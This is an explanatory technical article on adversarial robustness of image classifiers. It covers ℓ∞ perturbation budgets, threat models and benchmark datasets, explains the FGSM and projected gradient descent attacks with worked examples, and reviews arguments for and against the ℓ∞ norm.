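# Measuring and improving classifier robustness under ℓ∞-bounded perturbations

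## Classifiers, adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately makes small changes to its inputs. Researchers have studied it most in image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Measuring robustness requires a rule for what counts as slight. The most common rule limits how much any single colour value in the image may change, which is called a bound in the ℓ∞ norm (read "ell-infinity").

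Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They made barely visible changes to photographs that a network had labelled correctly, and the network then labelled every altered photograph they displayed "ostrich". Networks with a different design or different training data also misclassified many of the altered images.

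### Logits, loss and two gradients

To a classifier, a colour image is a list of numbers. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels becomes a vector x with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 entries. The classifier is a function f with adjustable weights θ that turns x into one score per class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to z_K for K classes, and the predicted label is the class with the largest one. A further function, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

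pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If y is the true label, the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on y:

L(θ, x, y) = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a three-class model gives a picture of a cat the logits 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and −1.0 for frog. The probabilities are 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, and the loss is 0.35. If someone alters the picture so that the logits become 1.2, 1.5 and −1.0, the cat probability drops to 0.41, the loss rises to 0.90, and the predicted label becomes "dog". A loss below log 2 (about 0.69) guarantees a correct label, because the true class then has more than half the probability. Above log 2, the label may be right or wrong. An attacker wants a wrong label but tries to increase the loss instead, because the loss changes smoothly as the picture changes, while the label switches abruptly.

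A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each quantity free to vary. Training holds the images fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the weights, ∇θL, to adjust θ so that the loss falls. An attacker holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, which for the small picture above has 3,072 entries. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that one colour value went up a little. For a small change δ,

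L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ δᵢ · ∂L/∂xᵢ

so the attacker can read off which way to push every value. The computation is cheap. Backpropagation, the layer-by-layer procedure that training already relies on, also yields the input gradient efficiently, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write this gradient in terms of the logits:

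∇ₓL = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ

In the cat example, the coefficients are −0.295 for cat, +0.259 for dog and +0.035 for frog. A step that increases the loss therefore lowers the cat score and mainly raises the dog score, since dog has the second-highest score.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Take a classifier f, an image x with true label y, a way D of measuring distance between images, and a perturbation budget ε. The altered image x′ = x + δ is an adversarial example if all of the following hold:

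- arg maxₖ fₖ(x′) ≠ y, meaning that the largest logit belongs to a wrong class
- D(x, x′) ≤ ε
- 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1 for every entry i

The last condition keeps x′ a real image, since image files can't store values below 0 or above 1. The definition also assumes that the true label of x′ is still y. If the change turned the cat into a dog, "dog" would be the right answer. None of the three conditions checks for this, so D and ε must be chosen to make the assumption hold. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give this assumption as the motive for the definition. They also note that usage varies. Many papers require that the classifier got x right to begin with, and some count any x′ as adversarial if its predicted label differs from that of x.

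The definition leads to two problems. The first is to determine whether any adversarial example lies within a fixed ε of x, which in practice means searching for the δ that maximises L(θ, x + δ, y). The second is to find the smallest δ that changes the label. Szegedy and colleagues posed the second problem, minimising the length of δ subject to a chosen wrong label and the valid pixel range, but most work with the ℓ∞ norm now addresses the first.

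### Threat models

A claim that a classifier is robust means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, either no experiment could refute the claim or any experiment could. An attack must also stay within the threat model to refute the claim. If a defence is meant to withstand changes of up to 1.5 in one norm, an adversarial example bounded only in some other norm may be interesting, but it doesn't show that the defence fails. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, arranges its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

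An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack is harder because it must produce a particular wrong label t chosen by the attacker. The difficulty depends on t, so *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. In some applications, only one kind of error helps the attacker. For example, a malware writer wants a detector to classify malware as harmless, and gains nothing if it classifies harmless software as malware.

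In a white-box attack the attacker can use the model's weights and gradients. In a black-box attack the attacker cannot, and may only be able to submit images and see the returned probabilities, or just the label. A transfer attack needs even less access, because the attacker builds adversarial examples against a substitute model and hopes that they also fool the real one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) shows how much the extra knowledge can help an attacker. A network trained to resist attack labelled 87.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly. A seven-step gradient search using the network's own weights cut this to 50.0%. The same search run against a separately trained copy produced images that cut it only to 64.2%, and images built against a copy with ordinary training cut it only to 86.0%. Reporting only the last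 figure would make the network look nearly invulnerable. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise assuming that the attacker knows everything about the defence, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. Robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box one, but not the reverse.

**Allowed change.** For images this is nearly always a norm and a budget.

### Four ways to measure a change

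A norm boils a list of changes δ down to a single size. For p of 1 or more, the ℓp norm is

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The ℓ1 norm of a perturbation δ is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows, the largest change dominates the ℓp norm, and in the limit only that change counts, which gives the ℓ∞ norm: ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|. The ℓ0 "norm", which is not strictly a norm, counts the entries that changed.

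The table gives all four for a change to four colour values, δ = (8, −4, 0, 1)/255, and for a 32-by-32 colour image in which each of the 3,072 values changes by 8/255.

| Norm | Measures | (8, −4, 0, 1)/255 | All 3,072 values moved by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of values changed | 3 | 3,072 |
| ℓ1 | sum of absolute changes | 13/255 ≈ 0.051 | 96.4 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line distance | 9/255 ≈ 0.035 | 1.74 |
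| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 |

As the bottom row shows, changing every value in an image uses no more of an ℓ∞ budget than changing one value by the same amount. The set of images within the budget, called the ℓ∞ ball, is a box with sides of length 2ε, because each coordinate may move by up to ε in either direction regardless of the others. Under an ℓ2 budget, the further one coordinate moves, the less room is left for the others. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for images of this size. That budget would rule out the full-image change in the last column, which has an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, but would allow one value to change by 0.4, or 102 of the 255 steps.

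(Papers differ in how they count for ℓ0. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so that a change to the red value alone and a change to all three colours both score 1.)

Goodfellow and colleagues argued for the ℓ∞ norm partly on the grounds that digital images already discard very small differences in each pixel value. It has become the most widely studied norm for adversarial perturbations.

### The datasets and their budgets

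Four collections of labelled images supply most of the numbers in this field:

- MNIST holds greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, in 10 classes. The customary budget is ε = 0.3.
- CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky created with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 classes such as frog, ship and truck, with 10,000 of them reserved for testing. The budget is 8/255.
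- CIFAR-100 has the same format and size but 100 classes, so only 600 images of each. The budget is again 8/255.
- ImageNet, in the version from the annual contest that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe, has much larger photographs and 1,000 classes. The budget is 4/255.

On the 0-to-255 scale, a budget of 8/255 lets a red value of 120 change to any of the 17 whole numbers from 112 to 128. A value of 3 can only change to something between 0 and 11, because values can't go below 0. The largest permitted shift is about 3% of the full range. Papers write this budget as ε = 8, ε = 8/255 or ε = 0.031, which all mean practically the same thing.

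The MNIST budget is much larger, at more than 76 steps out of 255, but it is tolerable because the digits are almost pure black and white. Background at 0 can rise to 0.3 and ink at 1 can fall to 0.7, and a reader can still tell them apart. Budgets above 0.5 are too large, because an attacker can then turn any image into the same uniform grey. Mądry and colleagues made this point when they criticised an earlier result of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. No classifier can label the grey image correctly for every original, so high accuracy at such a budget means that the attack was weak.

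### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. An image that the model mislabels without any perturbation counts as a failure in both, since δ = 0 is always within the budget. The gap between the two is usually large even for models built to resist attack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) averaged the results of 98 CIFAR-10 models trained with adversarial examples and found a mean clean accuracy of 87.49% and a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% at 8/255.

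What one would like to know is the true worst case: the share of test images for which no point anywhere in the ball produces an error. An attack can't deliver that. When it finds an adversarial example it settles the matter for that image, because anyone can feed the altered picture to the model and see the wrong label. When it finds nothing, there may be nothing to find, or the search may have missed it. Every image that is truly safe survives every attack, and some unsafe ones survive too, so the measured figure is always at least as high as the true one. It is an upper bound. (A lower bound takes a mathematical proof that the ball contains no error, which is the basis of certified accuracy.)

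Checking every point is infeasible. With 17 levels for each of 3,072 values, the box around one CIFAR-10 image can hold about 10³⁷⁸⁰ different pictures. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that nobody knows a method that stays feasible as the problem grows. Random sampling doesn't help much either, because misclassified points can be everywhere near an image and still be very hard to hit by chance. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to MNIST digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still got 51% right. On adversarial versions with roughly one-sixteenth of the distortion, the networks they were built to fool got none right.

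Measured robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack. Mądry and colleagues attacked the same trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 and measured 56.1% robust accuracy with a single gradient step, 50.0% with seven smaller steps, and 45.8% with twenty. Different attacks can also fail on different images, so the sensible way to combine them is to count an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. If two attacks defeat the network on opposite halves of the test set, robust accuracy is 50% under each attack alone, but the correct combined figure is zero.

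Increasing the attack from seven steps to twenty lowered that network's accuracy by about four percentage points. A weak attack can overestimate robustness by far more. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) retested PixelDefend, a published CIFAR-10 defence whose original evaluation reported 75% robust accuracy at 8/255. With a stronger search, its robust accuracy was below 10%.

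## Why the ℓ∞ norm became the standard budget

Szegedy and colleagues measured their perturbations by straight-line distance, the ℓ2 norm. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues switched to the ℓ∞ norm, and most of the field followed. Researchers have since given several reasons for the choice, some much stronger than others. A reason for using the norm doesn't always justify setting ε = 8/255.

### The precision of a pixel

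An 8-bit image stores each colour value in steps of 1/255, so saving the file discards any finer variation in the scene. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should therefore treat x and x + δ the same if every entry of δ is smaller than one step. This condition limits only the largest entry, which makes it an ℓ∞ bound, and the argument for it doesn't depend on human eyesight.

Networks do fail at about this scale. In one of their illustrations, a perturbation with ε = 0.007 changes the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gives to a photograph. After GoogLeNet's own rescaling of its inputs, 0.007 corresponds to the lowest bit of the 8-bit encoding. Carlini and Wagner later fooled another ImageNet network, Inception v3, by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. (Strictly, one bit is already the edge of the argument. Rounding can wipe out anything smaller,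 so one bit is the least that an attacker can save to a file.)

The argument from 8-bit precision supports an ℓ∞ budget of about 1/255, but not the larger budgets now in use. A budget of 8/255 allows a change of eight steps in each pixel value, and even the ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows four. An 8-bit file records a difference of eight steps, so a classifier that ignores it is ignoring information it has. Goodfellow and colleagues had to justify their MNIST experiments at ε = 0.25 separately, on the grounds that the digits are almost binary. That reasoning doesn't carry over to photographs, where the intermediate values matter.

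In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) call the ℓ∞ norm a "reasonable but arbitrary choice". They point out that it ignores how many pixels change, although people notice a change to the whole image far more easily than a change to a corner pixel.

### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues had a further reason to care about this norm, which came from their theory of why adversarial examples exist. Take a linear model whose score is w·x, the sum of each input value times its weight. Adding δ changes the score by Σᵢ wᵢδᵢ. If each δᵢ may be at most ε in size, the attacker does best to set δᵢ = +ε wherever the weight is positive and −ε wherever it is negative. The score then rises by

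ε Σᵢ |wᵢ| = εmn

where m is the mean absolute weight and n the number of inputs. The ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε however many inputs there are, while its effect grows in proportion to n.

A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 values, so with m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the shift is 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96. If the score is the cat logit minus the dog logit and the cat leads by 1.0, an attacker can remove nearly the whole lead by changing each value by about 3% of its range. With random noise of the same size, where the signs of δ are random and every weight has size 0.01, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical shift is εm√n ≈ 0.017, about 55 times smaller.

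Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on logistic regression, a linear model for two classes, which they trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits and 99% of the digits altered by the sign perturbation at ε = 0.25. For this model, the sign perturbation is the exact worst case within the ball, so no other perturbation in the ball could raise the error rate further.

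"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" proposed that deep networks fail for the same reason as linear models, where many small input changes add up in w·x. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because they make networks easier to train, and this near-linearity would let small changes add up in deep networks too. The main evidence was the success of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes each input coordinate by ε in the direction given by the sign of the loss gradient. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the digits that FGSM had altered.

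Some of the growth with n comes from the choice of norm. Changing all n values by ε gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of ε√n, so the corners of the ℓ∞ ball get further from its centre as n increases. Per unit of ℓ2 length, the shift grows only with √n.

### Evidence against the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin object that the original score w·x also grows with n, provided the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. The perturbation then changes the score by the same proportion in a large image as in a small one. To test this, they enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, increasing n about 51-fold, and trained a linear classifier (a support vector machine) at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits took an ℓ2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Divided by √n, both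 come to 0.16 per pixel, so the enlarged digits were no easier to attack. But the enlarged digits were interpolated copies with a little added noise, so the experiment shows that resolution alone doesn't matter, not what would happen with thousands of independent features.

They also built a linear problem with 10,000 inputs and no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to use only the right half. To reach its boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, and a person would also place that image between the classes. High dimension and linearity together are therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples.

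Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) reported the most direct test on deep networks in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Many networks use ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions within which the output is an exactly linear function of the input, plus a constant. Sotoudeh and Thakur wrote an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line between two images crosses between regions. They applied it to the line from a test image to the FGSM version that the network misclassified.

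The line between the two images crossed many linear regions, so the network wasn't linear in this neighbourhood. The line also tended to cross more regions than a line of equal length in a random direction. In one comparison of networks with ordinary training, the median ratio of the two counts was 1.36, but the lower quartile was 0.99, so this difference didn't hold for every image.

Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that this test is stricter than necessary, since neighbouring regions might have nearly the same slope. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each region along the way, weighted by the size of the region. The average error was above 250%. FGSM still fooled these networks, so the sign of the starting gradient remains useful to an attacker, but near-linearity can't be the reason. They also found that networks trained to resist attack had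 up to five times fewer regions for the same change in input. If excessive linearity caused the weakness, one would expect those networks to have more regions.

The εmn calculation remains correct for linear models, but it is poorly supported as an explanation of deep networks, and so is any argument for the ℓ∞ norm that depends on that explanation.

### The algebra of a box

The mathematical convenience of the norm survives all of this. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. To first order, a perturbation δ raises the loss by Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ, and if no entry of δ exceeds ε in size, then

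Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ ≤ Σᵢ |gᵢ||δᵢ| ≤ ε Σᵢ |gᵢ| = ε‖g‖₁

The first inequality becomes an equality when each δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ, and the second when each |δᵢ| equals ε. The choice δ = ε·sign(g) meets both conditions, so it increases the linearised loss by the maximum amount, ε‖g‖₁.

Zhao (2026) states in *From Approximation to Emergence* that, under an ℓp budget of ε, the largest first-order gain is ε‖g‖_q, where g is the gradient and 1/p + 1/q = 1. This general rule follows from Hölder's inequality, and the ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm. The table applies the rule to three input values with g = (0.6, −0.3, 0.1).

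| Norm of the budget | Best perturbation | First-order gain |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ε · (1, −1, 1) | 1.00ε |
| ℓ2 | ε · (0.88, −0.44, 0.15) | 0.68ε |
| ℓ1 | ε · (1, 0, 0) | 0.60ε |

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker changes every input value by the full amount allowed, even where the gradient is weak, whereas under an ℓ1 budget the attacker puts the whole change into the single most sensitive value.

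An attack that takes several steps can leave the ball and must then return to the nearest point inside it. This is projection, and for a box it is very simple. If the search has reached v, the task is to find the u that minimises Σᵢ (uᵢ − vᵢ)² with every uᵢ between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε. Each term and each constraint involves only one coordinate, so the coordinates separate:

uᵢ = min(max(vᵢ, xᵢ − ε), xᵢ + ε)

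Projecting a perturbed image back onto the ℓ∞ ball only requires clipping each pixel value to within ε of its original value. With a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, a red value that started at 120 and has climbed to 131 goes back to 128. The valid pixel range is also a box, so one more clip enforces it. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) also describes the ℓ2 version, which multiplies all of δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ if its norm exceeds ε. This is almost as simple, but when the valid pixel range cuts off part of the ℓ2 ball, rescaling and then clipping gives an allowed point that may not be the nearest one.

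Mądry and colleagues chose sign steps because they make the step size easier to set. With steps of 2/255, a pixel value that keeps moving in the same direction reaches the edge of an 8/255 budget in four steps, whether its gradient is large or tiny. All this largely explains why people like working with the ℓ∞ norm, but it gives no reason to think that an ℓ∞ ball contains the right images.

### Converting between norms

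The ℓ2 norm of a change to n values is between 1 and √n times its ℓ∞ norm. It reaches the upper limit when every value moves by the same amount, as in a full sign step. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and √3,072 is 55.4, so a full step of 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over the image would move each value by only 2.3/255. The gap between the two norms widens for larger images. At 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255 allows an ℓ2 norm of at most 4.6, so *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* pairs it with an ℓ2 budget of 5.

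A robust accuracy of 60% under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 does not mean the same as 60% under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, because which budget gives the attacker more depends on the gradient g. By the dual-norm rule, the attacker gains (8/255)‖g‖₁ under the ℓ∞ budget and 0.5‖g‖₂ under the ℓ2 budget. These are equal when ‖g‖₁ is about 16 times ‖g‖₂. A gradient spread evenly over k values has a ratio of √k, so the ℓ∞ budget gives the attacker more if the network's sensitivity is spread over more than about 250 of the 3,072 values, and the ℓ2 budget gives more if it is more concentrated.

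Attacks can also use very different amounts of the same ℓ∞ budget. In *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021) generated ImageNet adversarial examples against four networks and tested them on nine others, using ε = 16 on the 0-to-255 scale for every attack. They measured ℓ2 size as the root mean square change per value, which can't exceed 16. FGSM changes every pixel by the full 16. The root mean square change was around 7 for projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard many-step attack, and around 12 for variants that carry momentum from one step to the next.

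Attacks with larger ℓ2 size generally fooled the other networks more often. Chen and colleagues found that adding a loss term that rewards ℓ2 size improved transfer in every case. When they stopped each attack at a root mean square change of 15, almost all the differences between attacks disappeared, so part of the apparent superiority of some transfer attacks came from larger, more visible perturbations. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a large study in real computer-vision settings, also reports a correlation above 0.8 between ℓ2 size and the misclassification rate.

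This matters less for white-box robust accuracy, which depends on whether the network misclassifies any point in the ball, regardless of the perturbation's ℓ2 length. For transfer attacks, Chen and colleagues recommend fixing or reporting both norms. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) defines a threat model that gives each coordinate its own maximum change and limits the average absolute change over the whole image to 4/255. If every maximum were 8/255, the attacker could change at most half of the values by the full amount.

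### Carrying a known label to new images

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a different reason for the norm. Ideally one would test a classifier on arbitrary inputs, but these have no labels, and paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. A ball around a labelled image avoids this problem, because every point in it can be given the label of the image at the centre. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that the perturbation should be imperceptible. On this view, the budget should be as large as possible without changing the image's true class, so that the test covers more of the input space.

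A good norm for a perturbation budget assigns small distances to changes that keep the class and large distances to changes that alter it. Goodfellow compared norms on MNIST digits, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. The closest pair of different digits in ℓ2 was a 4 and a 9 at a distance of 2.83. A 4 with random noise of up to 0.3 on every pixel was still clearly a 4, yet its ℓ2 distance from the original was 4.8. Any ℓ2 ball large enough to include the noisy 4 could therefore include a 9. ℓ∞ orders these changes correctly. The noise measures 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart, so balls of radius 0.3 around those two digits don't overlap. The ℓ∞ limit prevents the attacker from changing a few pixels enough to erase or draw a whole stroke.

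This is the best argument for the norm on MNIST, but uniform noise is the kind of change that is small under ℓ∞, and Goodfellow concedes that ℓ0 and ℓ1 can do better in other examples. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already objected to an earlier version of the comparison, arguing that the result depends on the budget set for each norm and that the original choice was unfair to ℓ2. The paper accepts that ℓ∞ is probably better for the nearly binary digits, but it gives a toy example in which ℓ2 does better and leaves the question open for non-binary images such as photographs.

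### How 0.3 and 8/255 became fixed

Goodfellow's rule would set ε for CIFAR-10 at the largest budget that never changes the true class. The values now in use weren't calculated this way. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues set ε to 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 without deriving either number. They described the ℓ∞ ball as a natural notion of adversarial perturbation that recent work had studied, citing the 2014 paper, and added that more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity were an important direction for future research.

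They also released their code and invited the community to attack both networks in public challenges. Attacks had to stay within the stated norm and budget, so everyone worked on the same problem. By mid-2018 the MNIST network had withstood several months of these attacks, and Goodfellow reported that people regarded it as highly robust. When RobustBench opened its leaderboard in 2020, it ranked CIFAR-10 models at the same 8/255. Researchers who tested a new defence at a different budget would have had no results to compare it with.

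By 2018, papers had begun to justify the norm by its popularity. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) starts from "visually indistinguishable" changes, notes that this is hard to define rigorously, and adopts the ℓ∞ bound as the "most popular alternative". *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) studies ℓp threat models because they are well defined and widely used. This is partly reasonable, because two robust accuracies are comparable only if the norm and ε match, so a shared value is more useful than many different ones, even if it is arbitrary.

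Testing at a single ε can be misleading. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained at ε = 0.3 loses accuracy sharply just beyond that budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) plots robust accuracy against budget and identifies pairs of defences whose order reverses, which a leaderboard at one budget can't show. In these pairs, the defence that leads at the reference ε of AutoAttack, the usual set of test attacks, falls behind the other at larger budgets.

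*Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) makes the complaint more general, arguing that researchers often choose ε arbitrarily and justify it by looking at a few examples. It proposes setting ε separately for each model, dataset and norm, at the point where accuracy falls to one-third of its clean value, such as from 90% to 30%. This makes different norms comparable, but it can't replace a leaderboard budget, because every model then has the same relative accuracy under attack by construction, and models differ only in the ε needed to reach it.

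### Necessary for security, but not sufficient

The remaining argument is that an attacker who is free to change an image in any way can also change it slightly. If slight changes can fool a classifier, it isn't safe against that attacker, whatever else it can withstand. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend the ℓp threat model on these grounds as a minimal requirement for using models where security is critical, without claiming that it is enough.

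They also set out the standard objection that the model is too weak, because real attackers don't limit themselves to a ball, and also too strong, because it lets the attacker set every input value exactly. Only the second criticism threatens the claim of necessity. Someone who uploads an image file has that control, but someone who puts a sticker on a road sign doesn't, because distance, lighting and the camera all affect the input values. An adversarial example that needs 3,072 exact values may be of no use to the sticker attacker.

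In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) counted well over fifty papers in which the attacker receives a random image and may add a perturbation of ℓp size up to ε. They then looked for a real system whose attackers would need a change that nobody could distinguish from the original, and found no compelling case. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match have to get past a copyright detector, but they can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers will tolerate the result. Spammers compose their images from scratch, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

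Robustness inside the ball may still be necessary, but achieving it gains less if an attacker has an easier route outside the ball. It may also reduce clean accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a stop-sign classifier that resists tiny perturbations but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs. Goodfellow calculated that one ImageNet defence would be preferable to an undefended model only if at least about 7.1% of its inputs were adversarial, and even this figure assumes that the defence is as robust as measured.

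Mangal and colleagues offer a second defence by calling ℓp robustness the "bedrock" for robustness to other kinds of change. Goodfellow had once similarly hoped that the ball could serve as a toy game for basic research, and that a simple method that won it would also do well on inputs that are hard to measure. But by 2018, the best methods were those that optimised performance in the ball directly, and their robustness didn't extend beyond it. Even the MNIST network that had withstood months of public ℓ∞ attacks failed when the attacker switched to an ℓ1 budget.

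## How a projected gradient descent attack works

Once the norm and ε are fixed, the attacker still has to search the ball. FGSM does so in one step, using the sign of the loss gradient at the original image:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the fast gradient sign method on MNIST in 2014 with ε = 0.25. A shallow softmax classifier, which computes each digit's score as a linear function of the pixels, misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network misclassified 89.4% of them with an average confidence of 97.6%.

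A network can learn to resist FGSM, which uses only one gradient, without becoming robust. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images at 8/255. It then labelled 95.1% of FGSM-altered test images correctly, compared with 90.3% of unaltered ones, but an attack with seven smaller steps cut its accuracy to 0.0%. FGSM tests a single corner of the box around each image, and the network had learned to classify that corner correctly.

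### The algorithm

PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues had already proposed repeated sign steps with clipping, as Carlini and Wagner describe. Mądry and colleagues identified the procedure with projected gradient descent, a standard optimisation method, and ran it from random starting points. (The attacker is really climbing the loss, which is the same as descending on its negative.)

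The attacker chooses a budget ε, a step size α, a number of steps T and a number of runs R. For an image x with label y:

1. Pick a random point in the ball by adding to each value xᵢ a number drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. Clip the result to the range 0 to 1.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current point.
3. Add α · sign(g) to the current point.
4. Project back to the ball by clipping each value to between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε.
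5. Clip each value to the valid pixel range, 0 to 1.
6. If the classifier now gives a wrong label, save this point and stop. Otherwise, save it if its loss is the highest so far.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until the run has taken T steps.
8. Go back to step 1 for a new run, until there have been R runs.

Programmers often leave out step 6. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, point out that the standard PGD code in three popular attack libraries doesn't check for success between steps, so it always runs all T steps. This wastes computation and, if the code checks only the last point, can miss a success, because a later step may make the classifier label the image correctly again.

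### Two pixels by hand

In this example, an attack with ε = 8 and α = 2 perturbs a greyscale image on the 0-to-255 scale, and the gradients at two of its pixels stay positive. One pixel has an original value of 100 and happens to start at 105. The other has an original value of 250 and starts there.

| | Original value 100 (ball: 92 to 108) | Original value 250 (ball: 242 to 258) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 105 | 250 |
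| Step 1 | 107 | 252 |
| Step 2 | 109, projected to 108 | 254 |
| Step 3 | 110, projected to 108 | 256, clipped to 255 |

The ball stops the first pixel and the valid range stops the second.

FGSM would have moved both pixels to the same values, 108 and 255, in one step. If no gradient ever changed sign, PGD would end at the FGSM point for the whole image, given enough steps. PGD does better than FGSM because the gradient at each pixel depends on all the other pixels, so its sign can change as they change. If changes in the other pixels have made the first pixel's gradient negative by step 4, PGD moves that pixel back down to 106.

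The random start would normally give a pixel a fractional value such as 105.3, which is rounded when the image is saved. When the original value and ε are whole numbers, rounding can't take a pixel outside the ball, but it can make an attack that barely succeeded fail. Carlini and Wagner therefore count an attack as successful only if it still works after rounding.

### Step size and number of steps

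T steps of size α can move an input value by at most Tα, and the ball is 2ε wide, so an attack can reach every point in the ball from every starting point only if Tα ≥ 2ε. The seven-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 could move a value by at most 14 units in a ball 16 units wide. Their 40-step attack on MNIST, with α = 0.01, could move a value by at most 0.4 in a ball 0.6 wide. On MNIST, increasing the number of steps from 40 to 100 lowered the robust accuracy of their PGD-trained network from 93.2% to 91.8%.

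Steps can also be too large. At α = 2ε, every value with a non-zero gradient lands on an edge of its range at every step, so the search jumps between corners without trying the points in between. A common choice is α = ε/4, which is 2 units for a budget of 8. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos note in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) that the best fixed size depends heavily on the model, and that many later attacks start with large steps and shrink them. Auto-PGD, for example, adjusts the step size based on its progress.

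When PGD fools an image, it usually does so within a few steps. Doldo and colleagues ran it against twelve models with adversarial defences, and for the images it fooled, the median number of steps was two or three on every model. But a few images need hundreds or thousands of steps, and nobody knows in advance which ones, so the usual recommendation is at least 1,000. Running 1,000 steps on 10,000 test images takes up to ten million gradient computations, most of them on images that the attack never fools.

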